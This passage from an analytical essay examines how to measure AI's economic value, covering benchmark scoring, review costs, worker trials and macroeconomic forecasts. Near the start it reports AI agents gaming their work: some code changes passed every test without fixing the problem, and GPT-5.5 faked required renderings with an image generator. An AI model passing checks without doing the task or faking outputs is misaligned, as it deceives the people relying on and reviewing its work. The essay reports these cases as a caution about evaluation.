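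Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke unrelated code, or passed every test without fixing the original problem. A better prompt might prevent much of the untidiness, and METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a change after the first review. Automatic tests can also reject acceptable code, but METR found little sign of this. Maintainers who reviewed changes that had failed the tests found acceptable ones for only one of 27 problems.

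The comparison stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the present gap could be smaller. The gap may have been widening in METR's data, where acceptance rose about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to about four points a year, with a standard error of 12. The human changes in the sample were also small, averaging about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR comparison. Larger changes give an agent more ways to break a project's unwritten rules.

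For work other than code, the obvious replacement for an automatic test is an AI judge. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human reviewers, at about 3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Projects passed by people | Projects passed by the AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
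| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the new ones' performance by a factor of two to three. Some of its mistakes are easy to understand. For example, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. It made a crude, untextured 3D model and faked the picture with an image generator. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and current agents are often bad at using such software.

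A similar caution applies to the factor analysis of economic benchmarks, because models can rank in the same order on two tests even if the best model finishes few real jobs.

Agreement between human reviewers also needs careful interpretation. Scale Labs reports that its reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but when only 2.5% of projects pass, two reviewers who each passed projects at random at that rate would agree about 95% of the time.

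The best check is to have the people who would normally accept the work judge a sample without knowing its source. The sample should include human work, as METR's did. Otherwise, a 50% acceptance rate could mean either that the AI's work is poor or that the reviewers are strict. The sample should also include work from the newest model, since the AI judge's error appeared only with models the judge had not been adjusted for.

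### Partial credit and reliability

Suppose a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.95^10 = 0.599, or about 60%

This agent would score 95% on a benchmark that awards a tenth of the marks for each correct step, but 60% on one that counts only finished jobs. To finish 95% of jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time, which means making about a tenth as many mistakes.

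Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a request may get every step wrong, so its mistakes fall in fewer jobs and more of the other jobs succeed. Agents can also catch their own errors. If this one fixed four out of five, each step would succeed 99% of the time and it would finish about 90% of jobs. But a small early mistake can also make every later step harder, so that fewer jobs succeed.

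Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* publishes both kinds of score for 122 professional tasks from 55 industries. The table shows the four leading systems and how much text each produced.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score with partial credit | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 10.2 million |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 21.5 million |
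| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 5.1 million |

Partial credit adds about 30 points to every score. It also puts Astra ahead of Opus 5.5, even though Opus 5.5 passes slightly more tasks. Assuming a pass earns full marks, Gemini averaged 58% on the tasks it failed.

How useful that 58% is depends on the job. A half-finished market report can save an analyst a morning. A tax return with 58% of the boxes filled in correctly could be worse than a blank one, because someone has to find the mistakes. Partial credit is good for detecting progress before a model can finish anything, but the pass rate is better for estimating how many finished jobs a firm will get.

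Time horizons raise the same issue. In the ten-step example, the agent could get through 13 steps with about a 50% chance of success, but only four with a chance of 80%. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI coding model. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of the task, the horizon at any other success rate p is:

horizon at p = horizon at 50% × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

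For this model, that gives:

| Required success rate | Length of task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 162 minutes |
| 80% | 52 minutes |
| 95% | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes |

These are calculations from a simple assumption, not METR's measurements, and the starting figure is uncertain, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. They still show why a horizon of nearly three hours would be little help to a firm that needs 99% reliability.

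Newer models have much longer horizons, but the ratios between the rows stay the same if the assumption holds. The ratios change only if models get better at long tasks faster than they stop making occasional mistakes, or the other way round. Forecasters who multiply the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor are assuming that neither happens.

Applying a horizon from one field to another is also risky. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, so a ten-hour horizon in software doesn't imply that a model will succeed at half of all ten-hour design projects. The horizon is still closely related to what most benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability score, built from many benchmarks, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

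How a system's failures are distributed matters to a firm as well as how many there are. A system that scores 80% might always succeed on four kinds of task and always fail on the fifth, in which case the firm can give the fifth kind to a person. If it fails one time in five on every kind, somebody has to check everything. The average score is the same in both cases, but running each task ten times and counting the tasks the system completes every time can distinguish them.

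### The price of a finished job

AI companies usually charge by the token, but a firm needs to know what it pays for each completed task it can use. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026) is about the difference between these two prices.

On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 passed 53 tasks and Astra passed 52. Opus 5.5 produced about 406,000 output tokens per pass and Astra about 98,000, so at the same price per token, Opus 5.5's output would cost about four times as much. The two ran in different software, and the comparison leaves out the tokens the models read, so it isn't a fair measure of either model's efficiency. But it shows that a model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use.

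Failed attempts also cost money. A system that spends c per attempt and succeeds with probability p spends an average of c/p per success. In the Remote Labor Index tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and succeeded 15.8% of the time, so it spent at most $949 per successful project. For Opus 4.8, with a $50 limit and an 8.3% success rate, the maximum is about $600. The average project cost $633 with a freelancer. The actual AI costs were below these maximums, since most runs did not reach the limit, but they were not trivial.

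Somebody also has to find out which attempts succeeded. Suppose a professional lets the AI try first, checks the result and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. This saves time when:

p × time to do the job > time to check the AI's work

The average GDPval task takes a professional seven hours. According to Wan and colleagues, GDPval's reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on each piece of AI work. On these figures, letting the AI try first saves time only if it succeeds on more than 26% of tasks. At Opus 4.1's success rate of 47.6%, this saves about 91 minutes a task, or 22% of the working time, even though the AI's own work takes little human time.

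The real saving could be larger, because an expert grading a benchmark probably checks more carefully than a manager in a hurry, and a professional can often reuse parts of a rejected draft. It could also be smaller, because a missed error may cost far more than the time saved is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues found that letting the AI try first could save time and money in the cases they analysed, but they too counted the expert's review as part of the cost.

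Leaving out the review makes AI look extremely cheap. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) ran several open models on the 220 public GDPval tasks. When the AI's work was at least as good as the expert's, the paper valued it at the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation, and it counted failures as worth nothing. The best model, GLM 5.2, produced an average of $74.19 of value per task at a running cost of $1.92, and saved 1.64 hours of expert time.

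Those savings don't include any time for checking. If checking took 109 minutes for each piece of work, it would take longer than the 98 minutes saved. An AI judge also decided which tasks had succeeded. It agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, so the dollar values could be quite inaccurate.

Zeinali and colleagues' most informative comparison is between GLM 5.2 and experts who could use AI themselves. With AI, the experts took about 23% less time than without it, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often. The model's net value per unit of energy fell by 70%. Since the AI runs and their energy use were the same in both comparisons, its net value per task must also have fallen by 70%, from about $72 to about $22. A firm whose staff already use AI would therefore gain about $22 per task by replacing their work with the model's, before paying anyone to check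 it.

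## Following time saved by workers through to what firms produce

Checking is only one way a firm can lose the time that AI saves. Suppose that ten claims handlers at an insurer each spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing letters, and an AI system halves this. That frees 60 of the team's 400 weekly hours. The handlers then spend 20 hours checking the AI's letters and another 10 sorting out the mistakes they missed. With the remaining 30 hours, the team could handle about 8% more claims.

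The office may not settle more claims in the time its handlers save. If large claims all have to wait for one overworked surveyor, writing letters faster only makes the surveyor's queue longer. Some of the saved time also goes to coordination, since colleagues have to agree on who checks what. If the rest comes in ten-minute gaps between phone calls, the gaps are too short to start another claim. The office also can't settle more claims than customers make. If that number doesn't rise and the firm pays for the same hours, output per hour stays the same, although the handlers may be less tired or may write longer letters that are no more useful to anyone.

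An analyst should therefore time the whole task, including checks and corrections, count the claims the office finishes per paid hour, and then find out whether customers wanted any extra work. Most studies cover only part of this, and each method tends to be biased in its own way.

| Method | What it measures | Usual bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking workers | How much faster or more valuable they think their work has become | Too high, because people misjudge their own speed |
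| Randomised trial | Time and quality on set tasks, with and without AI | Misses losses elsewhere in the firm; too low if keen AI users refuse to take part |
| Company or platform records | Counts of activity, such as code changes | Too high as a measure of output; people may also adopt AI just as they get busier |
| Asking executives | The effect on the whole firm | Either way: small gains look like zero, and hopes affect forecasts |

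### Felt speed and measured speed

METR's first trial of AI coding tools (Becker et al., 2025) is the best-known evidence that workers' own reports of time saved can be wrong. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

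The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still relevant. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the developers thought it had taken about 80. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Fortune (2025) reported the trial alongside a warning from the economist Daron Acemoglu that gains from any technology also require changes in how firms work, further investment and better skills.

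METR's later trial pointed to a speed-up of about 6%, but METR (2026) considers the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of those who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. A developer who finishes three overlapping tasks in 90 minutes may appear to have spent 90 minutes on each. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

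Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked mainly about the value of their work rather than its speed, and the two can differ a lot. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, the task is done ten times as fast. But if the chart is worth only as much as two hours of the researcher's usual work, the value created in that hour has doubled.

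The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the gain is that large. If these workers overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in the first trial, the true range would be from slightly below 1 to about 1.3. They were answering a different question about newer tools, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error. Still, the calculation shows that a self-reported doubling could correspond to a modest gain. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported has the same weakness.

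### How much a better model helps

Most trials compare AI with no AI. To judge whether progress in AI research carries over, it's more useful to know what happens when workers get a better model. Merali (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, either without AI or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7.

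Across all 13 models, AI raised basic pay per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. People finished about 8% faster for each year newer the model was, which is roughly two minutes off a 25-minute task.

Merali attributes 56% of this yearly gain to growth in training compute and the other 44% to better algorithms. The split is uncertain, because the estimated effect of compute alone is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the share credited to algorithms includes anything else that changed, such as users' growing skill. Taken at face value, though, it gives a rough estimate of how much these workers would gain from faster AI research. If the algorithmic part doubled while compute grew as before, the yearly cut in task time would rise from about 8% to about 11%, well short of doubling. After ten years at those rates, a task would take 31% of its original time instead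 of 44%.

The slope also differed between kinds of task:

| | Analysis and writing | Several steps in other software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Interpreting the results of a statistical test | Making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it |
| Cut in time per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8% (could be zero) |
| Extra earnings per minute from any AI, with bonuses | $1.58 | $0.34 (could be zero) |

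The difference in earnings is barely statistically significant. The two slopes are weaker evidence that progress helps one kind of work more, because the 4.8% estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be close to 10.7%. Participants also had only a text chatbot that could not operate other software, as current agents can, so the trial probably understates how much AI now helps with this kind of task.

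More surprisingly, Merali found that giving people a better model had almost no effect on the quality of their finished work. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, each tenfold increase in training compute raised their grade by about half a point, and the best models averaged over 6. But people working with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse.

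Pay may be part of the reason, since nobody earned more for a 6 than for a 5. A firm could recover some of the lost quality by telling staff to leave good drafts alone, but staff would have to recognise which drafts are good, and these participants apparently could not.

### A company that set out to double its output

Studies of short tasks cannot show what happens once the work reaches colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers to follow a mid-sized software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code.

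The company reached that level in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase reflects everything that changed at the company in between, not only AI use. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

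Even this figure depends on the method. Estimates of the average gain since each developer adopted AI run from about 14% to 42%. The lowest estimates compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI. He and colleagues think this understates a gain that grows with use. In their data, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising for months. But productive developers also write more code with AI, so some of the later rise may reflect who used it most.

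The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so staff don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they easily could have. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in those begun before 2022, and the smaller rise could be chance. A bank that depends on decades-old software should therefore be cautious about applying the company's average to itself.

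The extra code had to go through review. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
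| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Whether this was a loss depends on what the human reviewers would have caught. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring about sudden failures but less so about code that works today and will be hard to modify in three years. He and his colleagues also acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

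After the target was set, AI-written pull requests at this company took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. On public projects, by contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, even though most of the agents' pull requests drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents such as OpenAI's Codex may get simpler tasks.

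Some quick merges may also have had little scrutiny. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower. Still, an analyst should find out whether anyone looked at the code before counting fast merging as a gain.

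### From code to releases to users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI affected successive stages of software production for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The last stage is a release, a packaged version of a program for people to use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. The table adds together the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

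| Measure | With AI, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Amdahl's formula offers one way to interpret the drop from commits to releases. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast, everything else stayed the same, and releases came out 1.3 times as fast. The share of the work that was coding would be:

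s = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) = 0.36

Coding would be about 36% of the release process, and even instant coding would raise releases only 1.56-fold.

This is only an illustration, because commits count saved changes and nobody timed the work. The 2.8-fold rise in commits includes agents that work alone, but Demirer and colleagues could not measure those agents' effect on releases, so the 1.3-fold rise in releases leaves it out. Without those agents, commits rose about 2.4-fold, and the implied share of time spent coding becomes 40%. Measuring coding by lines of code gives 24%. The real share of time that programmers spend coding can't depend on which measure an analyst chooses.

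The samples also differ. The estimate for releases covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, about 2,800 of the 17,300 who took up Claude Code. The figures average each person's percentage change, so a hobbyist counts as much as a professional. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The equal weighting matters because agents that work alongside a programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

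The gap between commits and releases may have causes other than slow human work. A team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much into each one without releasing more often. Releases also lag behind code, and their rise built up gradually over the 30 weeks of the study. Some of the extra commits may belong to experiments that nobody meant to release. Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found that commits rose by 23% after people adopted it, which is well below the effect of AI agents but not negligible.

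Demirer and colleagues favour a bottleneck explanation and fit a model to it. At each stage, the output of the previous stage combines with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for review. If G is the gain arriving from the previous stage, the gain that leaves the next one is:

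(0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Lines of code rose by 228%, so G starts at 3.28. Repeating the calculation stage by stage gives the right-hand column below.

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain in the fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
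| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The model fits the data well, although that is fairly easy with two adjustable numbers and five data points. In the model, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, because the gain has to pass through five stages of human work. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised releases by 20%, more than double that limit. If the model is roughly right, those agents must also be helping with later stages, as Demirer and colleagues believe. Those stages could then limit releases less as AI takes on more of the review and testing.

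A release that nobody uses adds little to the economy, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at how much people used new apps in app stores. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and extensions for Google's Chrome browser also increased, though less sharply. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new apps during their first three months was flat or falling. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

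Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps are not giving people choices that suit them better, but that seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rises by a third. The flat total is better evidence that there has been no large gain so far, but it can't show whether the apps are poor or people haven't found them. App store data also leave out software that firms build for their own use, which may provide much of the benefit.

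An earlier study found a much smaller effect on coding itself. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised code contributions by 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues reported a 180% rise in commits, and the older tools in the earlier study probably explain part of the difference. AI can write a large share of code but increase output only slightly if people would have written most of that code anyway.

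### Whether managers would notice

Surveys of executives across all kinds of firm suggest much smaller gains than the studies of programmers. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to *High hopes*, an investment newsletter's account of the survey, 69% of firms were using AI, but executives reported that it had raised productivity by about 0.3% over three years. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. In a separate survey, American employees put the past gain at 0.5% and the expected gain at 0.9%.

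Light use would produce a small gain. Average use was 1.5 hours a week. If people used that time to do work that would otherwise have taken two hours, they would save half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week, before any losses to checking or waiting. A gain of 0.3% is about seven minutes a week. Large gains on particular tasks can therefore occur with almost no gain for the firm, and heavier use could change the result even if the models stayed the same.

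Among the British companies in the survey, the share using AI tools rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% by January 2026. *High hopes* describes a bleaker MIT report, which made headlines in 2025 and put the share of businesses getting no return from AI at 95%.

However, financial returns are an awkward measure of productivity. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and competition forces them to cut prices, clients benefit but the firms' profits may not change. Spending on AI also reduces profit immediately, while the benefits may come later. And a count of firms with any return would stay the same if those firms' gains rose from 1% to 5%.

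Executives also probably can't detect a gain of a few percent. A firm's output per worker changes every year with orders, prices, staff turnover and much else, and nobody can see what it would have been without AI. An executive whose firm gained 2% may reasonably answer "none", which pulls the survey average towards zero. Another who has just approved a large AI budget may overstate the gain because they prefer to think it was worth the money.

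Suppose output per worker at a typical firm varies by about 10% a year (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% gain, researchers would need to compare about 400 firms that use AI with 400 similar firms that don't. For a 0.3% gain, they would need over 17,000 in each group. Yotzov and colleagues' survey is large, but it collects executives' impressions, and a large sample wouldn't correct an error that most executives share.

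A company with many similar branches has a better chance of detecting a gain. An insurer could give AI to a random half of its offices and compare claims settled per paid hour, counting reopened claims as unfinished. If the offices' results normally vary by only 3% after allowing for the previous year's performance, about 35 offices in each group would be enough to detect a 2% gain. The insurer would have to keep AI out of the other offices for the length of the trial. Staff may no longer accept this, as METR found with its developers.

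## Adding up the effect on the whole economy

A trial across one insurer's offices can't show the effect on national output. If the offices with AI settle claims faster and win customers from a rival, the rival's output falls and national output may not change.

Economists estimate AI's effect on the national economy in two ways. One is to estimate how much AI lowers the cost of particular tasks, then scale that up to the whole economy. This isolates AI's effect but relies on guesses about how widely firms will use it. The other is to look for AI's effect in national productivity statistics. This avoids those guesses, but the statistics also include the effects of everything else that happened to the economy.

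### Multiplying up from tasks

Economists who work from below mostly use Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in one activity, TFP rises by the saving in that activity multiplied by the activity's share of the economy's costs. If clerical work accounts for 2% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The version for AI, as *AI Economics* (2026) sets it out, has four factors:

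TFP gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those where using it pays × labour's share of costs × saving per task

The best-known low forecast, by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses this method. It first appeared in 2024 and covers ten years. Acemoglu took from earlier studies that AI could do about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, and that using it would be worth the cost on 23% of those within the decade. Trials of early chatbots suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half the cost of the work in question. Multiplying these gives:

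0.199 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.27 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

That is the total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the trials used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He thought the ten-year total was more likely to be below 0.53%.

The table updates three of the factors and shows what happens to the 0.66% when each one changes alone.

| Factor | Acemoglu's value | Value from newer evidence | Ten-year TFP gain |
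| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can do | 19.9% | 38% | 1.3% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 22% to 69% | 0.6% to 2.0% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 22% to 45% | 0.5% to 1.1% |

The 38% is the share of tasks on which Wan and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time, with every task counted equally regardless of pay. The lower value for adoption is the US Census Bureau's measure of the share of firms using AI, which reached 22% in July 2026, and the upper value is the share in the international survey of executives. The lower value for savings, 22%, is the time saved on GDPval's tasks after an expert has checked the AI's work, and the upper value, 45%, is the time saving implied by the 81% rise in pay per minute that Merali found.

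The estimate depends most on adoption. With every factor at its highest value, the gain is 6.3% over ten years, or about 0.6% a year. Aghion and Bunel, two economists who questioned Acemoglu's choice of evidence in 2024, got a similar result of 0.7 percentage points a year, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The same formula can therefore produce forecasts that differ tenfold.

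The formula uses the share of suitable work that firms give to AI, and neither adoption figure measures quite that. A firm can count as a user because its marketing department writes newsletters with a chatbot, and average use in the executive survey was light. Today's adoption is also a poor guide for a ten-year forecast. The Census Bureau's measure rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, and at that pace it would take nearly eight more years to reach 69%.

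Firms can adopt only the models that developers let them use. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the same month but restricted access at first. A withheld model has no users outside the laboratory, so it has no direct effect on other firms' output, however well it does on benchmarks. It can still help them indirectly if the laboratory uses it to improve a product it sells, or publishes something useful that the model discovered.

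Anyone comparing AI progress with productivity should therefore date a model from when ordinary firms could first use it. Dating it from its first benchmark score makes research gains seem to reach the economy more slowly than they do, because some of the delay comes from the developer's decision to hold the model back. Forecasts of when gains will reach the economy should still include that delay.

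### Why the shortcut fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem works for small improvements because they hardly change an activity's share of costs, but a large improvement can change that share a lot. Jones and Tonetti give the example of computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid to information technology peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms bought far more computing power, but its price fell even faster. An analyst who still used the peak share would overstate the value of a further improvement by more than 40%.

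In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones explains the pattern with "weak links", or bottlenecks. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

To see how weak links limit growth, divide the economy into two halves of equal weight that are hard to substitute for each other. The first might be everything people do at a computer, and the second everything else. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula for output has the same form as the one for two training processes:

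1/Y = 0.5/Y1 + 0.5/Y2

In this example, both halves start at 1 and AI improves only the first. The shortcut in the table keeps the first half's weight at 50% throughout.

| Output of the first half | Total output by Hulten's shortcut | Total output in the model | First half's share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 9% |
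| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 1% |
| no limit | no limit | 2 | 0% |

The shortcut is almost exactly right for a 10% improvement but wrong by a factor of five for a hundredfold improvement. Total output can at most double, because people eventually have all the computer work they could want and the second half hasn't changed.

This limit assumes that everyone stays in the same kind of job. If the first half no longer needed any workers, and they could all do the other work equally well, the second half would also double and total output would be four times its starting level. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the real gain would arrive slowly and probably be smaller. Even the fourfold gain would happen only once, and after that the economy could grow only as fast as the second half improves.

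Jones and Tonetti derive a general formula for this kind of case. If activities with a share s of GDP become unlimited, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, GDP is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The next table applies it to three cases, again assuming that workers do not move. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ.

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
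| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half the economy | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The row for software matters most for judging AI research, since better coding is the gain that laboratories report most confidently. On these figures, free and perfect software would raise GDP by about 1 or 2%, which is a lot of money but less than the US economy normally grows in a year. The calculation leaves out anything people might invent with unlimited software, such as better robots.

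The value of σ is uncertain, and it greatly affects the results in the lower rows. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines, while σ describes a fixed division of tasks. They also take the falling income share of computers as evidence that σ is below 1.

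Even with a low σ, AI could have a large effect by taking over more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine that becomes good enough at a task replaces the worker completely, and the task stops being a weak link. They estimate that US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks in that time, even with the same improvements to the machines they already had. Improving at tasks that machines already do is worth less and less, so growth depends on automating new ones, which supports the distinction between narrow and broad capability.

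The 87% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum amount by which machines improve faster than people each year falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, which removes most of the argument for a large effect.

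### From 0.07% to 20% a year

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could make sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year possible. At those rates, the economy would be 2.6 to 6.2 times as large after ten years. Acemoglu's 0.66% refers to total factor productivity (TFP). GDP would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest, but that explains very little of the difference between the two estimates.

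Larger values in Acemoglu's formula don't explain it either. Suppose AI could do every task, every firm used it for all of them, and the labour cost fell to nothing. Production costs would fall by 53.5%, so the same spending would buy about 2.15 times as much. Spread over ten years, that is about 8% a year, still below the bottom of Amodei's range. (The theorem isn't valid for changes anywhere near this large, but the calculation shows how far apart the two forecasts are.)

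Amodei's range must depend on things the formula leaves out, most importantly invention. In the optimistic scenario Charles Jones describes, billions of virtual research assistants, each running 100 times faster than a person, design better chips, robots and medicines, and the robots then take over physical work. Acemoglu instead estimates the effect of doing existing tasks more cheaply with roughly the technology of 2023. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper about AI's whole effect on the economy shouldn't leave out the most important channels. That is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but the estimate is still useful as a forecast of what early chatbots alone would do. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out any growth from reinvesting AI revenue in compute.

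The two forecasts also differ on how soon AI gets past the weak links. With σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP by 19%, which is less than two years of growth at 10%. The economy could keep growing at that rate for a decade only if AI also improved building, nursing and transport within a few years, and firms adopted it about as fast as it appeared.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also puts most of the disagreement down to weak links. But forecasts that accept weak links can still differ widely. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in the equations around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that automation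 will come much earlier than Jones allows. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it found in Jones's work.

Long-run history supports the slower forecasts. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet. Jones takes this as a reason to expect AI's effects to take decades, but still expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did. No past technology came close to automating every task, so the record is less informative about an AI that could.

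### What the productivity statistics show

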